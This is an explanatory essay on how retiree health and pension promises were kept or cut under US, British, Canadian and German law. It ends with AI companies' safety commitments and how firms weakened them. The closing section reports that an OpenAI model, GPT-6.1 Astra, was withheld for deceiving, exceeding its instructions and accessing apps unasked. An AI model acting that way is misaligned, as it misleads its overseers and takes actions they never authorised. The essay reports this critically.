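General Motors (GM) began paying part of the cost of its salaried retirees' health insurance in 1961 and the full cost of basic coverage in 1964. A 1974 booklet for employees promised basic coverage "at Corporation expense for your lifetime." But booklets from 1965 on had also contained a reservation-of-rights clause, in which GM kept the right to "modify, revoke, suspend, terminate, or change the Program" at any time. AI companies' safety frameworks similarly contain provisions for revising them.

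In 1988 GM used that power. Retirees with traditional insurance had to pay the first $200 of their yearly medical costs and then 20 percent of the rest, up to another $500. Someone who had paid nothing for basic coverage could now owe $700 a year. GM also dropped coverage for vision and hearing aids, though it improved some other benefits. A group of 114 retirees sued, seeking to represent about 84,000.

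The retirees lost in *Sprague v. General Motors Corporation* (1998), which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard en banc. The majority saw no contradiction between GM's promise of free lifetime health coverage and the clause allowing GM to change the plan, because the plan at the time included both. The court said that because the law does not require health benefits to vest, they vest only if the employer clearly states that intent.

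About 50,000 of the retirees had a stronger argument. GM had persuaded them to retire early, and many had received summaries saying the company would pay for their health insurance for life. They argued that they had given up their jobs in exchange for that promise, which made it a separate contract. The majority replied that many of them had signed forms accepting only the "applicable" benefits, which were subject to the clause. Five of the 13 judges would have let at least some of the early retirees' claims go forward.

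The dissenters had the better argument about what the workers could have known. Chief Judge Boyce Martin counted eight editions of GM's main booklets for current employees. All eight promised lifetime coverage, but only four contained the clause, and he found no edition with it between 1974 and 1985. GM's retirement booklets did warn of possible changes, but employees may have received them only after retiring. The majority answered that a summary can leave things out, and that omitting the clause from a booklet did not remove a power written into the plan.

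The majority also worried that enforcing informal promises would discourage employers from offering benefits at all. The concern was reasonable, but leaving employers free to cut benefits did not preserve them either. The decision did not depend on GM's ability to pay. Under GM's health plan, as under Studebaker's pension plan, the company could reduce what it paid whether or not it was in financial distress.

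### Promises in union contracts

Retirees with union contracts did better for a time. *Retiree Medical Litigation's Dirty Little Secret* (2009), by the law firm Jones Day, reported that employers had generally succeeded in shifting costs to salaried retirees but not to those with union contracts. The main reason in the Sixth Circuit was a 1983 case, *UAW v. Yard-Man*. The court reasoned that a union would be unlikely to leave its retirees' health insurance to later negotiations, so if a contract was unclear, the union and employer had probably intended the coverage to last for life.

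The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in a case about a polyester plant in West Virginia. M&G Polymers bought the plant in 2000 and signed a three-year agreement with the union. Workers whose age and years of service added up to at least 95 when they retired would receive "a full Company contribution" to their health insurance. In December 2006, M&G announced that retirees would have to start contributing. About 500 of them sued, according to OnLabor's *Determining Whether Retiree Benefits Vest for Life*.

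In *M&G Polymers v. Tackett* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that *Yard-Man* had put "a thumb on the scale" in the retirees' favor. It told courts to read these agreements like other contracts, whose obligations ordinarily end when the contract does. M&G had agreed to provide the benefits "for the duration of this Agreement."

The ruling sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether M&G's retirees had lost. Four justices added that a contract could promise lifetime coverage without saying so expressly. They pointed to a clause under which a retiree's widow or widower would keep the insurance until death or remarriage. A union can still win lifetime coverage, but it now needs to get that into the contract, where an employer is more likely to notice the cost and refuse.

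Clear wording has sometimes been enough. Groom Law Group (2022), a benefits law firm, lists phrases that courts have treated as signs of a lifetime commitment, such as benefits that "will be continued for the rest of your life." GM's booklets were almost as definite, but its plan also contained the clause.

### What retirees can claim in bankruptcy

When the steelmaker LTV entered bankruptcy in July 1986, it told its 68,000 retirees that it would temporarily stop paying for their medical and life insurance, according to Keating's *Good Intentions, Bad Economics*. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation later insured most of the shortfall in the company's pensions, but the health benefits had no insurer. Congress responded with the *Retiree Benefits Bankruptcy Protection Act of 1988*, which added section 1114 to the bankruptcy law.

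Section 1114, in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2007), requires a company that is reorganizing to keep paying retiree health benefits until it reaches an agreement with the retirees' representative or persuades the court to order a cut. These payments rank ahead of most of the company's older debts. The court must order a cut if it finds that

- the company gave the representative the relevant information and proposed only the changes it needed in order to reorganize;
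- the representative refused the proposal without good cause;
- the cut is necessary for the reorganization, treats everyone affected fairly and is clearly favored once the court has weighed the interests on each side.

These rules delay cuts and give retirees some bargaining power, but they don't supply any money. In 2020 a bankruptcy court approved a settlement that let the coal company Murray Energy stop paying for the health benefits of about 2,200 retired miners and their families, according to Cohen, Weiss and Simon's *Ohio Bankruptcy Court Allows Employer to Discontinue Retiree Health Benefits*. Under the law, benefits "as modified shall continue to be paid," but the court accepted a modification that reduced the company's payments to nothing. Congress has protected some miners' health benefits since 1992, so retired miners don't always become uninsured when an employer stops paying,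 but most other retirees have no such protection.

Retirees fare worse if a company liquidates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Effect of Firm Bankruptcy on Retiree Benefits* (2015) explains that their health claims have no priority over those of other unsecured creditors, and that the company can usually pay nothing toward retirees' coverage. A pension trust, by contrast, would still hold whatever the employer had paid into it.

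Section 1114 can give retirees more protection when their employer is in bankruptcy than when it is not. A bankruptcy court allowed the car-parts maker Visteon to end health and life insurance for about 2,100 retirees without following the section's procedures. The retirees appealed, and the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed the decision. The procedures apply even if the employer could have ended the benefits freely outside bankruptcy, according to a summary by the law firm Bayard (2012). An employer could therefore try to cut benefits before filing. Since 2005, courts have generally had to reverse cuts that an insolvent company made in the 180 days before it filed, but that rule does not cover a cut made seven months before filing.

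Some retirees got more because they had a strong union. In GM's 2009 bankruptcy, the United Auto Workers accepted shares in the reorganized company as part of the funding for a separate health insurance trust for its retirees. The retirees would keep the trust if GM failed again, but its value depended partly on GM's share price. Pension trusts avoid most of that risk because ERISA limits how many employer shares they can hold.

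### Costs, accounting and Medicare

Pensions and retiree health insurance differed in how predictable their costs were, as well as in legal protection. A typical pension pays a fixed number of dollars a month, while a promise of health insurance commits the employer to whatever medical care will cost in 20 years. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*, reports that premiums for family coverage at work rose 55 percent between 2016 and 2026, compared with 39.6 percent for consumer prices. If a retiree's insurance followed the same path, coverage that cost $1,000 a month in 2016 would now cost $1,550, while a pension of $1,000 a month would still cost $1,000.

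Rising medical costs gave employers a strong reason to cut retiree health insurance, and they could do so because the law left it voluntary. Pension shortfalls also grew expensive when investments lost value, but a solvent employer still could not cut the pensions people had earned.

Until the early 1990s, many employers recorded the cost of retiree health insurance only as they paid it. A new accounting standard, FAS 106, then required them to record it while the employees were still working. Some companies recorded the whole backlog at once. EBRI lists charges of $2.7 billion at General Electric, $2.3 billion at IBM and $1 billion each at Alcoa and Lockheed. According to Mercer, employers began closing their plans to new hires in 1993, after the change.

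The new accounting standard required companies to show investors medical costs they already faced, and a company could reduce the reported debt by cutting the benefit. In Mercer's account, the standard treated the insurance as deferred pay, but the Supreme Court later said in *Tackett* that it was not deferred pay under ERISA. Employers thus had to report the promise as a debt but could often cancel it. The accounting change probably sped up the decline, though it cannot explain GM's cuts, which came several years earlier.

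Medicare made it easier to drop health coverage for older retirees, who would still have basic insurance. But it probably wasn't the main cause of the decline, because coverage fell at least as much for retirees under 65, who had no such substitute. Jones Day cites federal figures for private employers of all sizes. Before 2000, as many as 21.6 percent offered coverage to early retirees and 19.5 percent to those old enough for Medicare. By 2005, about 13 percent offered it to either group.

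Medicare may have had more influence on which retirees large employers still cover. In 2025, 82 percent of large firms with retiree coverage offered it to early retirees, and 54 percent offered it to those of Medicare age.

### How much of the difference the law explains

The law explains little of the fall in new promises. The share of private workers in traditional pension plans also fell sharply, despite ERISA's protections. Pension and health coverage are measured differently, so their rates of decline aren't strictly comparable, but legal protection did not keep employers offering pensions. It may even have discouraged them, as Langbein argues.

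The law does explain what happened to people who had already done the work. Suppose an employer freezes its pension plan and ends health coverage for future retirees on the same day. A 58-year-old with 30 years' service keeps the pension earned over those years but loses all of the promised health insurance. Ending coverage for future retirees was a common way to cut. In a survey of 333 large private firms with retiree coverage, 8 percent ended it for future retirees in 2004, according to California Healthline's *Many Employers Share Increased Health Care Costs With Retirees, Survey Finds*.

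GM's salaried retirees are the best single comparison because the same company had promised them both a pension and health care. In 1988 GM could make them pay up to $700 a year toward their health care, but it could not take $700 a year from the pensions they had earned. The law accounts for nearly all of that difference while an employer remains solvent. In a bankruptcy it accounts for much of the difference, because only the pension was backed by mandatory funding and federal insurance.

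The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the law, since Congress may have exempted health insurance from vesting partly because its cost is so hard to predict. If the law had made the insurance as hard to withdraw as a pension, employers would probably have promised it to fewer people, or promised a fixed sum toward premiums instead of full coverage. Retirees would have borne more of the rise in medical costs, but they would have known that before they retired.

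Bargaining power also matters. In 2025, 46 percent of large firms with some union workers offered retiree coverage, compared with 20 percent of those with none. Unions are more common in older firms and in government, which may explain part of the difference.

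## Did other countries protect pensions better?

Britain protects pensions better now than it did before 2005, and its regulator can demand money from a company's individual owners, which American pension law seldom allows. But Britain built this system only after tens of thousands of workers lost pensions that the government had described as safe. Canada relied mostly on what pensioners could recover from bankrupt employers, which was often too little. Germany made employers insure one another, and that has held up well.

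### Britain's weak funding rule

Robert Maxwell, the owner of the Daily Mirror, died in November 1991. Investigators then found that more than £400 million was missing from his companies' pension funds. Maxwell had used much of it to prop up his indebted businesses. Unlike the shortfall at Studebaker, this was theft. The British Parliament responded in 1995 with stricter rules for the trustees who run pension plans and compensation for plans that lose money through dishonesty. The successor to that compensation scheme paid out more than £100 million in 2025/26.

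The same law introduced a minimum funding requirement for all defined benefit plans. According to the Pensions Action Group, which campaigned for workers who lost their pensions, the government designed the requirement to give members who had not yet retired only a 50% chance of a full pension.

The rule was this weak because it valued younger members' pensions as if their money would grow in the stock market for years. Suppose it would cost 60 to buy the retirees' pensions from an insurer and 80 to buy the younger members' pensions, but the rule counts the younger members' pensions as only 40. A plan with assets of 100 then passes. If the employer fails, the retirees are paid first and receive 60, which leaves the younger members with 40, half of what they have earned.

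Allied Steel and Wire (ASW), a steelmaker based in Cardiff, went bankrupt in 2002 with deficits in its pension plans. Retirees had priority, so most of the loss fell on people who were still working, including some with decades of service. ASW was one of many such cases. Eurofound's *Government criticised over occupational pension schemes* reports that more than 85,000 people lost benefits when their plans closed.

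In 2006 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, found officials guilty of maladministration. Government guides had told workers that the law protected their pensions without explaining what could happen if a plan closed. Yet the Pensions Action Group points out that the actuarial profession had warned the Treasury in May 2000 of "a large and worrying gap" in security. The weak rule may itself have done some harm, because workers who believed the assurances had no reason to save elsewhere.

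In 2004 the government set up the taxpayer-funded Financial Assistance Scheme for people whose plans had already failed. It eventually promised 90 percent of the pension a worker had earned, but Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 10th February 2015* (2015), a record of a Commons debate, explains that this was not 90 percent of what ASW's workers had expected. One reason is that the scheme paid no annual increases on pensions earned before April 1997. After 20 years of 2.5 percent inflation, a pension fixed at £9,000 buys what £5,500 bought at the start.

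Parliament changed this in April 2026. Members whose old plans promised increases on pensions earned before 1997 will get increases of up to 2.5 percent a year from January 2027, according to the Pension Protection Fund (2026). By then, ASW's workers will have waited more than 24 years, and the law doesn't make up for the increases they missed.

### How the regulator reaches an owner

The Pensions Act 2004 created an insurer, the Pension Protection Fund (PPF), which opened in April 2005. If an employer becomes insolvent and its pension plan is too poorly funded, the PPF takes over the plan. The PPF's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) puts cover at 100 percent of the pension for members who have reached their plan's retirement age and 90 percent for most others. Later increases may be smaller than the plan had promised.

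Insurance alone would have tempted owners to leave their deficits with the PPF, so the Act gave a new body, the Pensions Regulator, two ways to make someone other than the employer pay.

| | Contribution notice | Financial support direction |
|---|---|---|
| What it demands | A cash payment | Lasting financial support for the plan |
| Whom it can reach | Connected companies and individuals | Connected companies, and individuals in limited cases |
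| What triggers it | An act, or a failure to act, that harmed the plan | An employer too weak to support its plan |
| Time limit for starting a case | Six years after the act | Two years after the date on which the regulator assesses the employer |

Both powers are explained in The Pensions Regulator's *Regulatory intervention report issued under section 89 of the Pensions Act 2004* (2017). To reach a parent company or a former owner, the regulator goes through these steps:

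1. It estimates the employer's debt to the plan, based on what an insurance company would charge to take over every member's full pension.
2. For a contribution notice, it must show that a main purpose of the act was to avoid or reduce that debt, or that the act made members materially less likely to receive their pensions. The second test doesn't require bad intent.
3. For a financial support direction, it usually shows that the employer's resources are worth less than half the debt and that a connected company could make up the difference. If the debt is 100 and the employer has 30, a parent with at least 20 is within reach, even if it did nothing wrong.
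4. Under either power, it must show that the demand is reasonable, given the target's relationship with the employer, its part in events and what it gained.
5. It sends the target a warning notice with its evidence. A separate panel then decides the case, and the target can ask a tribunal to hear it again and later appeal to the courts on points of law.

American law is simpler, because every company in the employer's controlled group is automatically liable. The British regulator has to argue each case, which is slow, but it can pursue an individual, or a parent company that has already sold the employer.

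### BHS

The department store chain BHS tested both powers. The family of the retailer Sir Philip Green bought it in 2000, when insuring its pensions in full would have cost £39 million more than its two plans held. By 2012 the gap had grown to £514.5 million. The regulator accepts that part of the increase came from economic changes that hurt nearly every British plan.

As at Studebaker, the date for clearing the deficit kept getting later. The 2006 agreement allowed ten years, the 2009 agreement 12.5 and the 2012 agreement 23. The regulator was worried by the 2012 agreement when it received it in autumn 2013, but didn't ask to meet the trustees until the following May. It later admitted that it could have acted faster.

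In March 2015 BHS's parent company, Taveta, sold the chain to Retail Acquisitions. The regulator had written to Taveta six days earlier asking for information, got none, and learned from a public announcement that the sale had gone through. BHS entered insolvency proceedings in April 2016, with about 19,000 people in its pension plans.

The regulator alleged that a main purpose of the sale was to postpone BHS's insolvency until Taveta no longer owned the chain, or that the sale had materially harmed the plans. In November 2016 it sent warning notices to Green and Taveta. They settled in February 2017 for up to £363 million without admitting liability, so no panel ruled on the allegations.

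That was about 64 percent of the £571 million that full insurance would have required in 2015. The money funded a new plan whose benefits were worth, on average, 88 percent of what BHS had promised. More than 99 percent of members could get at least 80 percent of their promised benefits.

Members got a good result, but it took nearly two years, 123 formal demands for information and a review of almost 100,000 documents. Public pressure probably helped, since Green had told a parliamentary committee in June 2016 that he would resolve the problem. In *Pensions Regulator should match actions to words after BHS settlement*, the Work and Pensions Committee welcomed the money but criticized the regulator for not being "nimbler" earlier.

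The power is also limited by what the target can pay. The Pensions Regulator's *Newburgh Engineering Co Ltd Pension and Assurance Scheme* describes an employer that moved £16 million of assets to other companies in its group before it failed. The regulator recovered £3.52 million of an £8.84 million debt, taking all the cash the targets had.

### Carillion

Carillion, a construction company that also ran public services, had no wealthy parent company to pursue, so its pensioners needed the regulator to make Carillion pay while it still could. The trustees asked for £65 million a year and Carillion offered £33.4 million, according to portfolio institutional's *Carillion bosses saw pensions as “waste of money” damning report reveals* (2018). When they could not agree, the law allowed the regulator to set the contributions.

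The Pensions Regulator threatened seven times to force Carillion to pay more into its pension schemes, but never did. The House of Commons' Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and Work and Pensions Committees concluded in *Carillion* (2018) that the threats were empty and the directors knew it. Meanwhile, the company raised its dividend every year. Its last was a record £79 million, of which it paid £55 million in June 2017. A month later it announced that its contracts were worth £845 million less than it had reported. It went into liquidation in January 2018 with £29 million in cash, leaving the Pension Protection Fund to take on 27,000 scheme members.

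The £79 million would have covered two and a half years of the gap between what the trustees requested and what the company offered. But it was about 8 percent of the plans' £990 million deficit, so canceling it would not have saved the pensions. Years of higher contributions might have done much more, though they could also have hastened the collapse.

In autumn 2017 the trustees agreed to give up contributions so that Carillion could borrow more, a decision the regulator endorsed, according to the committee chairman quoted by The Independent. Such a concession can be sensible if it keeps an employer in business, but Carillion lasted only a few more months.

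### Criminal penalties

The collapses of BHS and Carillion led Parliament to add two criminal offences in the Pension Schemes Act 2021, each with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. The first is acting with the intention of avoiding the employer's debt to its pension plan. The second is putting members' pensions at material risk when the person knew, or should have known, that this would happen. For either offence, prosecutors must show that the person had no reasonable excuse.

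The offences can apply to directors, owners, lenders and advisers. The threat of prison can deter a director even when the company is insolvent and a fine would not. But the law covers only conduct since October 2021, and a company can still legally pay an ordinary dividend while its pension plan has a deficit. Carillion's directors might well have argued that a £79 million dividend was too small to matter beside a £990 million deficit.

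The Act also made contribution notices easier to obtain by adding two tests that don't require the regulator to prove why someone acted. The first is met if an act materially reduced what the plan would have recovered had the employer failed immediately afterward. The second is met if the act removed resources from the employer that were large compared with its pension debt.

### How much Britain owes to interest rates

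Britain's pension insurance looks very secure in 2026. The Pension Protection Fund (PPF) charged conventional plans no levy in 2025/26 and will charge none in 2026/27. It would have held reserves of £13.7 billion in March 2026 even after allowing for the new pre-1997 increases. The fund's *PPF 7800 index* (2026) put the combined surplus of the 4,838 plans it covers at £264 billion at the end of June.

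That surplus belongs to the individual plans, and one plan's surplus can't be used to pay another's pensions. In June, 1,018 plans still had deficits, totalling £21.8 billion. The index also compares assets with PPF compensation, which is lower than the full pension, and did not yet include the new increases. Actuarial Post's *PPF publishes 21st edition of The Purple Book* (2026) reports a surplus of £193.6 billion for March with those increases included. The surplus was only £49.7 billion when measured against the cost of insuring full pensions, though it was the first the PPF had reported on that basis.

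Much of the improvement came from higher interest rates. A plan that owes £100 in 20 years needs £82 today if its money earns 1 percent a year, but only £41 if it earns 4.5 percent. Plans mostly base this calculation on the yields on gilts, or British government bonds.

The clearest evidence is from the year to March 2023, when gilt yields rose sharply. The Pension Protection Fund's *PPF 7800 Update April 2023* (2023) shows that the plans' assets fell by £227 billion, but their liabilities fell by £393 billion, so their combined surplus grew by £166 billion. The surplus had been £47 billion in 2021, according to the Fund's *Purple Book confirms accelerated improvement in DB scheme funding* (2023), and it had grown by £217 billion by June 2026.

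That one year therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth. The estimate is rough, because the PPF has since changed how it calculates the figures, and employers' contributions also helped. Still, most of the improvement would probably have happened even if the British regulator had done nothing new after 2021.

Higher rates created much of the surplus, and the plans have since locked in a large part of it. They now hold about 70 percent of their assets in bonds, which gain value when rates fall, so a fall in rates would not simply reverse the surplus. The PPF estimates that a 0.3 percentage point rise in gilt yields would cut assets by 3.6 percent and liabilities by 3.7 percent, leaving the ratio between them almost unchanged.

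### Canada and priority in bankruptcy

Canada has no national pension insurer. Ontario has a guarantee fund, but it covered only the first C$1,000 of a monthly pension when the telecoms manufacturer Nortel filed for creditor protection in 2009. The deficit in Nortel's pension plans ranked as an ordinary unsecured debt. Selling the company's businesses and patents raised about US$7.3 billion, but creditors in several countries fought over the money until 2017, while retirees lived on reduced pensions.

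The retailer Sears Canada failed in 2017 with a pension shortfall of roughly C$270 million, and some retirees initially lost up to 30 percent of their monthly payments. In 2013 the company had paid its shareholders C$509 million in dividends, nearly twice the later shortfall.

In 2023 Canada's Parliament passed a law that puts pension deficits ahead of secured lenders in bankruptcy, with a transition period for existing plans. Suppose a failed company has assets of 100 and owes 80 to a bank with a claim on its property, 30 to its pension plan and 40 to suppliers and others. Under the old rules the bank got its 80, and the pension plan and the others split the remaining 20, with about 9 going to the plan and 11 to the others. Under the new rules the plan gets its full 30, the bank gets 70 and the others get nothing.

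Critics warned that lenders would charge more or lend less to companies with pension plans. In this example, the bank loses an extra 10 if the company fails. It could cover that by raising its interest rate by about a quarter of a percentage point if the chance of failure is 2 percent a year, or by about 1.25 points if the chance is 10 percent. The critics are right that the rule could hurt struggling companies just when they need credit, and it gives employers another reason to close their plans. But the added cost for a healthy company is small, and lenders can ask about a pension deficit before they lend. Suppliers have less opportunity to protect themselves, and in the example they lose more than the bank.

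Priority also can't let a pension plan recover more than the company's remaining assets are worth. If those assets were worth only 15, the plan would recover at most half of the 30 it was owed.

### Germany's mutual insurance

Many German employers keep pension money in the business instead of a separate trust, so without insurance, workers could lose their pensions in a bankruptcy. Since 1975, these employers have had to belong to a mutual insurance association, the Pensions-Sicherungs-Verein, which takes over pensions when a member fails. Each year it divides the cost of that year's failures among the surviving employers in proportion to the pensions they have promised.

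The retail group Arcandor, which owned the Karstadt department stores, collapsed in 2009. The association's charge rose from €1.80 per €1,000 of insured pension obligations in 2008 to €14.20 in 2009. An employer with €10 million of insured obligations owed €142,000, up from €18,000 the year before, although it could spread part of the payment over the next four years.

Arcandor's pensioners were protected because other employers could not refuse to pay. As in the United States, what most employers pay does not depend on how likely they are to fail. The system also needs enough healthy employers left to share the bill after a bad year.

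| Mechanism | Failure that tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee oversight before 1995 (Britain) | Maxwell, 1991 | More than £400 million went missing |
| Minimum funding rule (Britain) | ASW, 2002 | Retirees came first, younger members lost heavily and taxpayers later paid part of the loss |
| Owner and affiliate liability (Britain) | BHS, 2016 | A settlement of up to £363 million and benefits worth 88 percent on average |
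| Power to set contributions (Britain) | Carillion, 2018 | The regulator never used it, and dividends continued |
| Pension insurance (Britain) | Carillion, 2018 | The PPF took over, with reduced pensions for members |
| Unsecured claims in bankruptcy (Canada) | Nortel, 2009, and Sears Canada, 2017 | Retirees' pensions fell, and Parliament later gave deficits priority |
| Compulsory mutual insurance (Germany) | Arcandor, 2009 | Insured pensions continued, and employers' charges rose almost eightfold |

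## What have AI labs promised, and what have they kept?

AI companies have kept many of their promises to publish information, though some published late or not at all. Their record on expensive promises is shorter and more mixed. OpenAI reportedly never gave its safety researchers the computing power it pledged in 2023, but in September 2026 it held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests. By mid-2026, four leading companies had weakened their pledges to stop work on dangerous models.

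### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a set of voluntary promises to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight things they agreed to do:

- test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
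- protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model);
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognize AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended these promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The promises have no fixed end date, and nobody is responsible for deciding when regulations meet that condition. They outlasted the administration that obtained them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the promises stayed in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive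 order on AI.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the framework's limits. Four more companies signed later.

Publishing a framework required no extra work from some signatories. In a progress report before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit.

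Companies also made promises of their own. OpenAI made one of the most concrete in July 2023. It pledged that over the next four years, it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

### Scoring the White House promises

Only one of the eight White House promises, the one on public reporting, requires companies to tell the public what they have done. Wang and colleagues therefore worked from what the companies had chosen to publish. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text, and asked them about all 16 companies.

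A company scored 1 on a question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers each scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The scoring therefore uses public disclosure as a proxy for conduct. A company that protects its models well but keeps its methods secret scores 0, while a company that publicizes a modest step can score 1. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

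The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better.

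The gap in scores between early and later signatories probably has more to do with differences between the companies than with when they signed. Inflection, an early signatory, scored 36.7 percent, below the later group's average, while the other six early signatories averaged about 74 percent. Those six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

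Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above 66.7 percent. Some of those companies mostly don't build models, and others may have good security they prefer not to describe. But for each of the three security questions, at least one company earned the point, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

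The next-weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, where the average score was 34.4 percent and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse here, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it.

Companies scored highest on the promise to label AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2 percent. That average is inflated because companies that make no such content passed automatically. The eight that do make it averaged 83.9 percent, still higher than the average for any other promise.

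The overall score also favors companies that publish a lot. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 questions, while the security of model weights accounts for only three. A company could therefore leave its model weights unprotected and still score 90 percent.

### Late reports and missing frameworks

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that the documentation would come with the full release. That would justify the delay for a small trial, but the public could already use the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its own safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

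Neither case clearly breaches the White House promises, which set no deadline for the reports and cover only models more powerful than the company's best existing one. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with that second limit. Google's report was late by any ordinary standard, since people need safety information when they start using a model, but the promises didn't require it by then.

The Seoul promise had a deadline of February 2025, which makes it easier to check. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft framework by then, and it took six months to produce the final version it had promised within three. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This is the clearest broken promise in the record, and keeping it would have been fairly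 cheap.

Mistral defended its general approach to safety in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It told Axios that businesses can add their own safety controls because it publishes its models' weights, and that a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. Outside scrutiny is an advantage of open models, but Mistral can't recall weights once people have copied them, so it has more reason than its rivals to set out its tests before release.

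### OpenAI's computing pledge

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that was to use the pledged computing power, less than a year after announcing the team. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had just resigned, writing that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" but did not address the 20 percent figure. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing 20 percent.

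A breach would be hard to prove. The four years run until mid-2027, and outsiders don't know how much computing power OpenAI had in 2023. The pledge also covers a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grows. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and has 1,000 now, the promised 20 units have fallen from a fifth of its total to a fiftieth. OpenAI could therefore technically meet the pledge near the deadline with a small share of its computing power, but that wouldn't help the researchers who had too little when it was scarce.

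### Pledges the companies loosened

OpenAI added the clause about rivals that release risky models without safeguards when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in the overall risk. Fortune reported that the clause was one of the changes that drew criticism at the time. When OpenAI described its response to Astra's hacking abilities in August 2026, it did not invoke the clause and instead tightened its controls.

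The same revision removed the risk of AI persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It reserved the framework for dangers that met five tests, including being measurable and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Those are sensible tests for an emergency procedure, but the change dropped a check OpenAI had promised to make before release.

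*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post critical of the revision, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework also lets OpenAI's leadership reject its internal safety group's advice, although a board committee oversees those decisions.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Google DeepMind makes a serious argument in its framework that its protections work for society only if all relevant developers provide similar ones. But all four companies had signed the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control, and the main part of that promise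 did not depend on what rivals did.

Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses. When Google dropped its ban on AI weapons in 2025, it argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. However, Anthropic kept some limits and lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

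The institute's seven reviewers also graded nine companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows their grades next to the White House scores.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Overall grade, 2026 | Published safety framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google) | C | Yes |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | Yes |
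| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | No |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | No |

The grades measure the quality of a company's safety work as well as whether it keeps its promises. xAI has a framework, for example, but the reviewers found that it doesn't link crossing a threshold to any decision about release. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in six months. One criticism was that outside testers finished only after OpenAI's own staff had been using the model widely.

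Axios points out that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so a different panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of the frameworks.

### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. The model was more prone to deception than earlier models.

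OpenAI gave up a lot by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially at working without human help. The loss was temporary, and customers waited a few weeks longer than planned. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month in *AI #195*.

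The decision also partly served OpenAI's commercial interests. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts doesn't want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions. A model that customers liked but that endangered other people would be a harder test of OpenAI's commitments.

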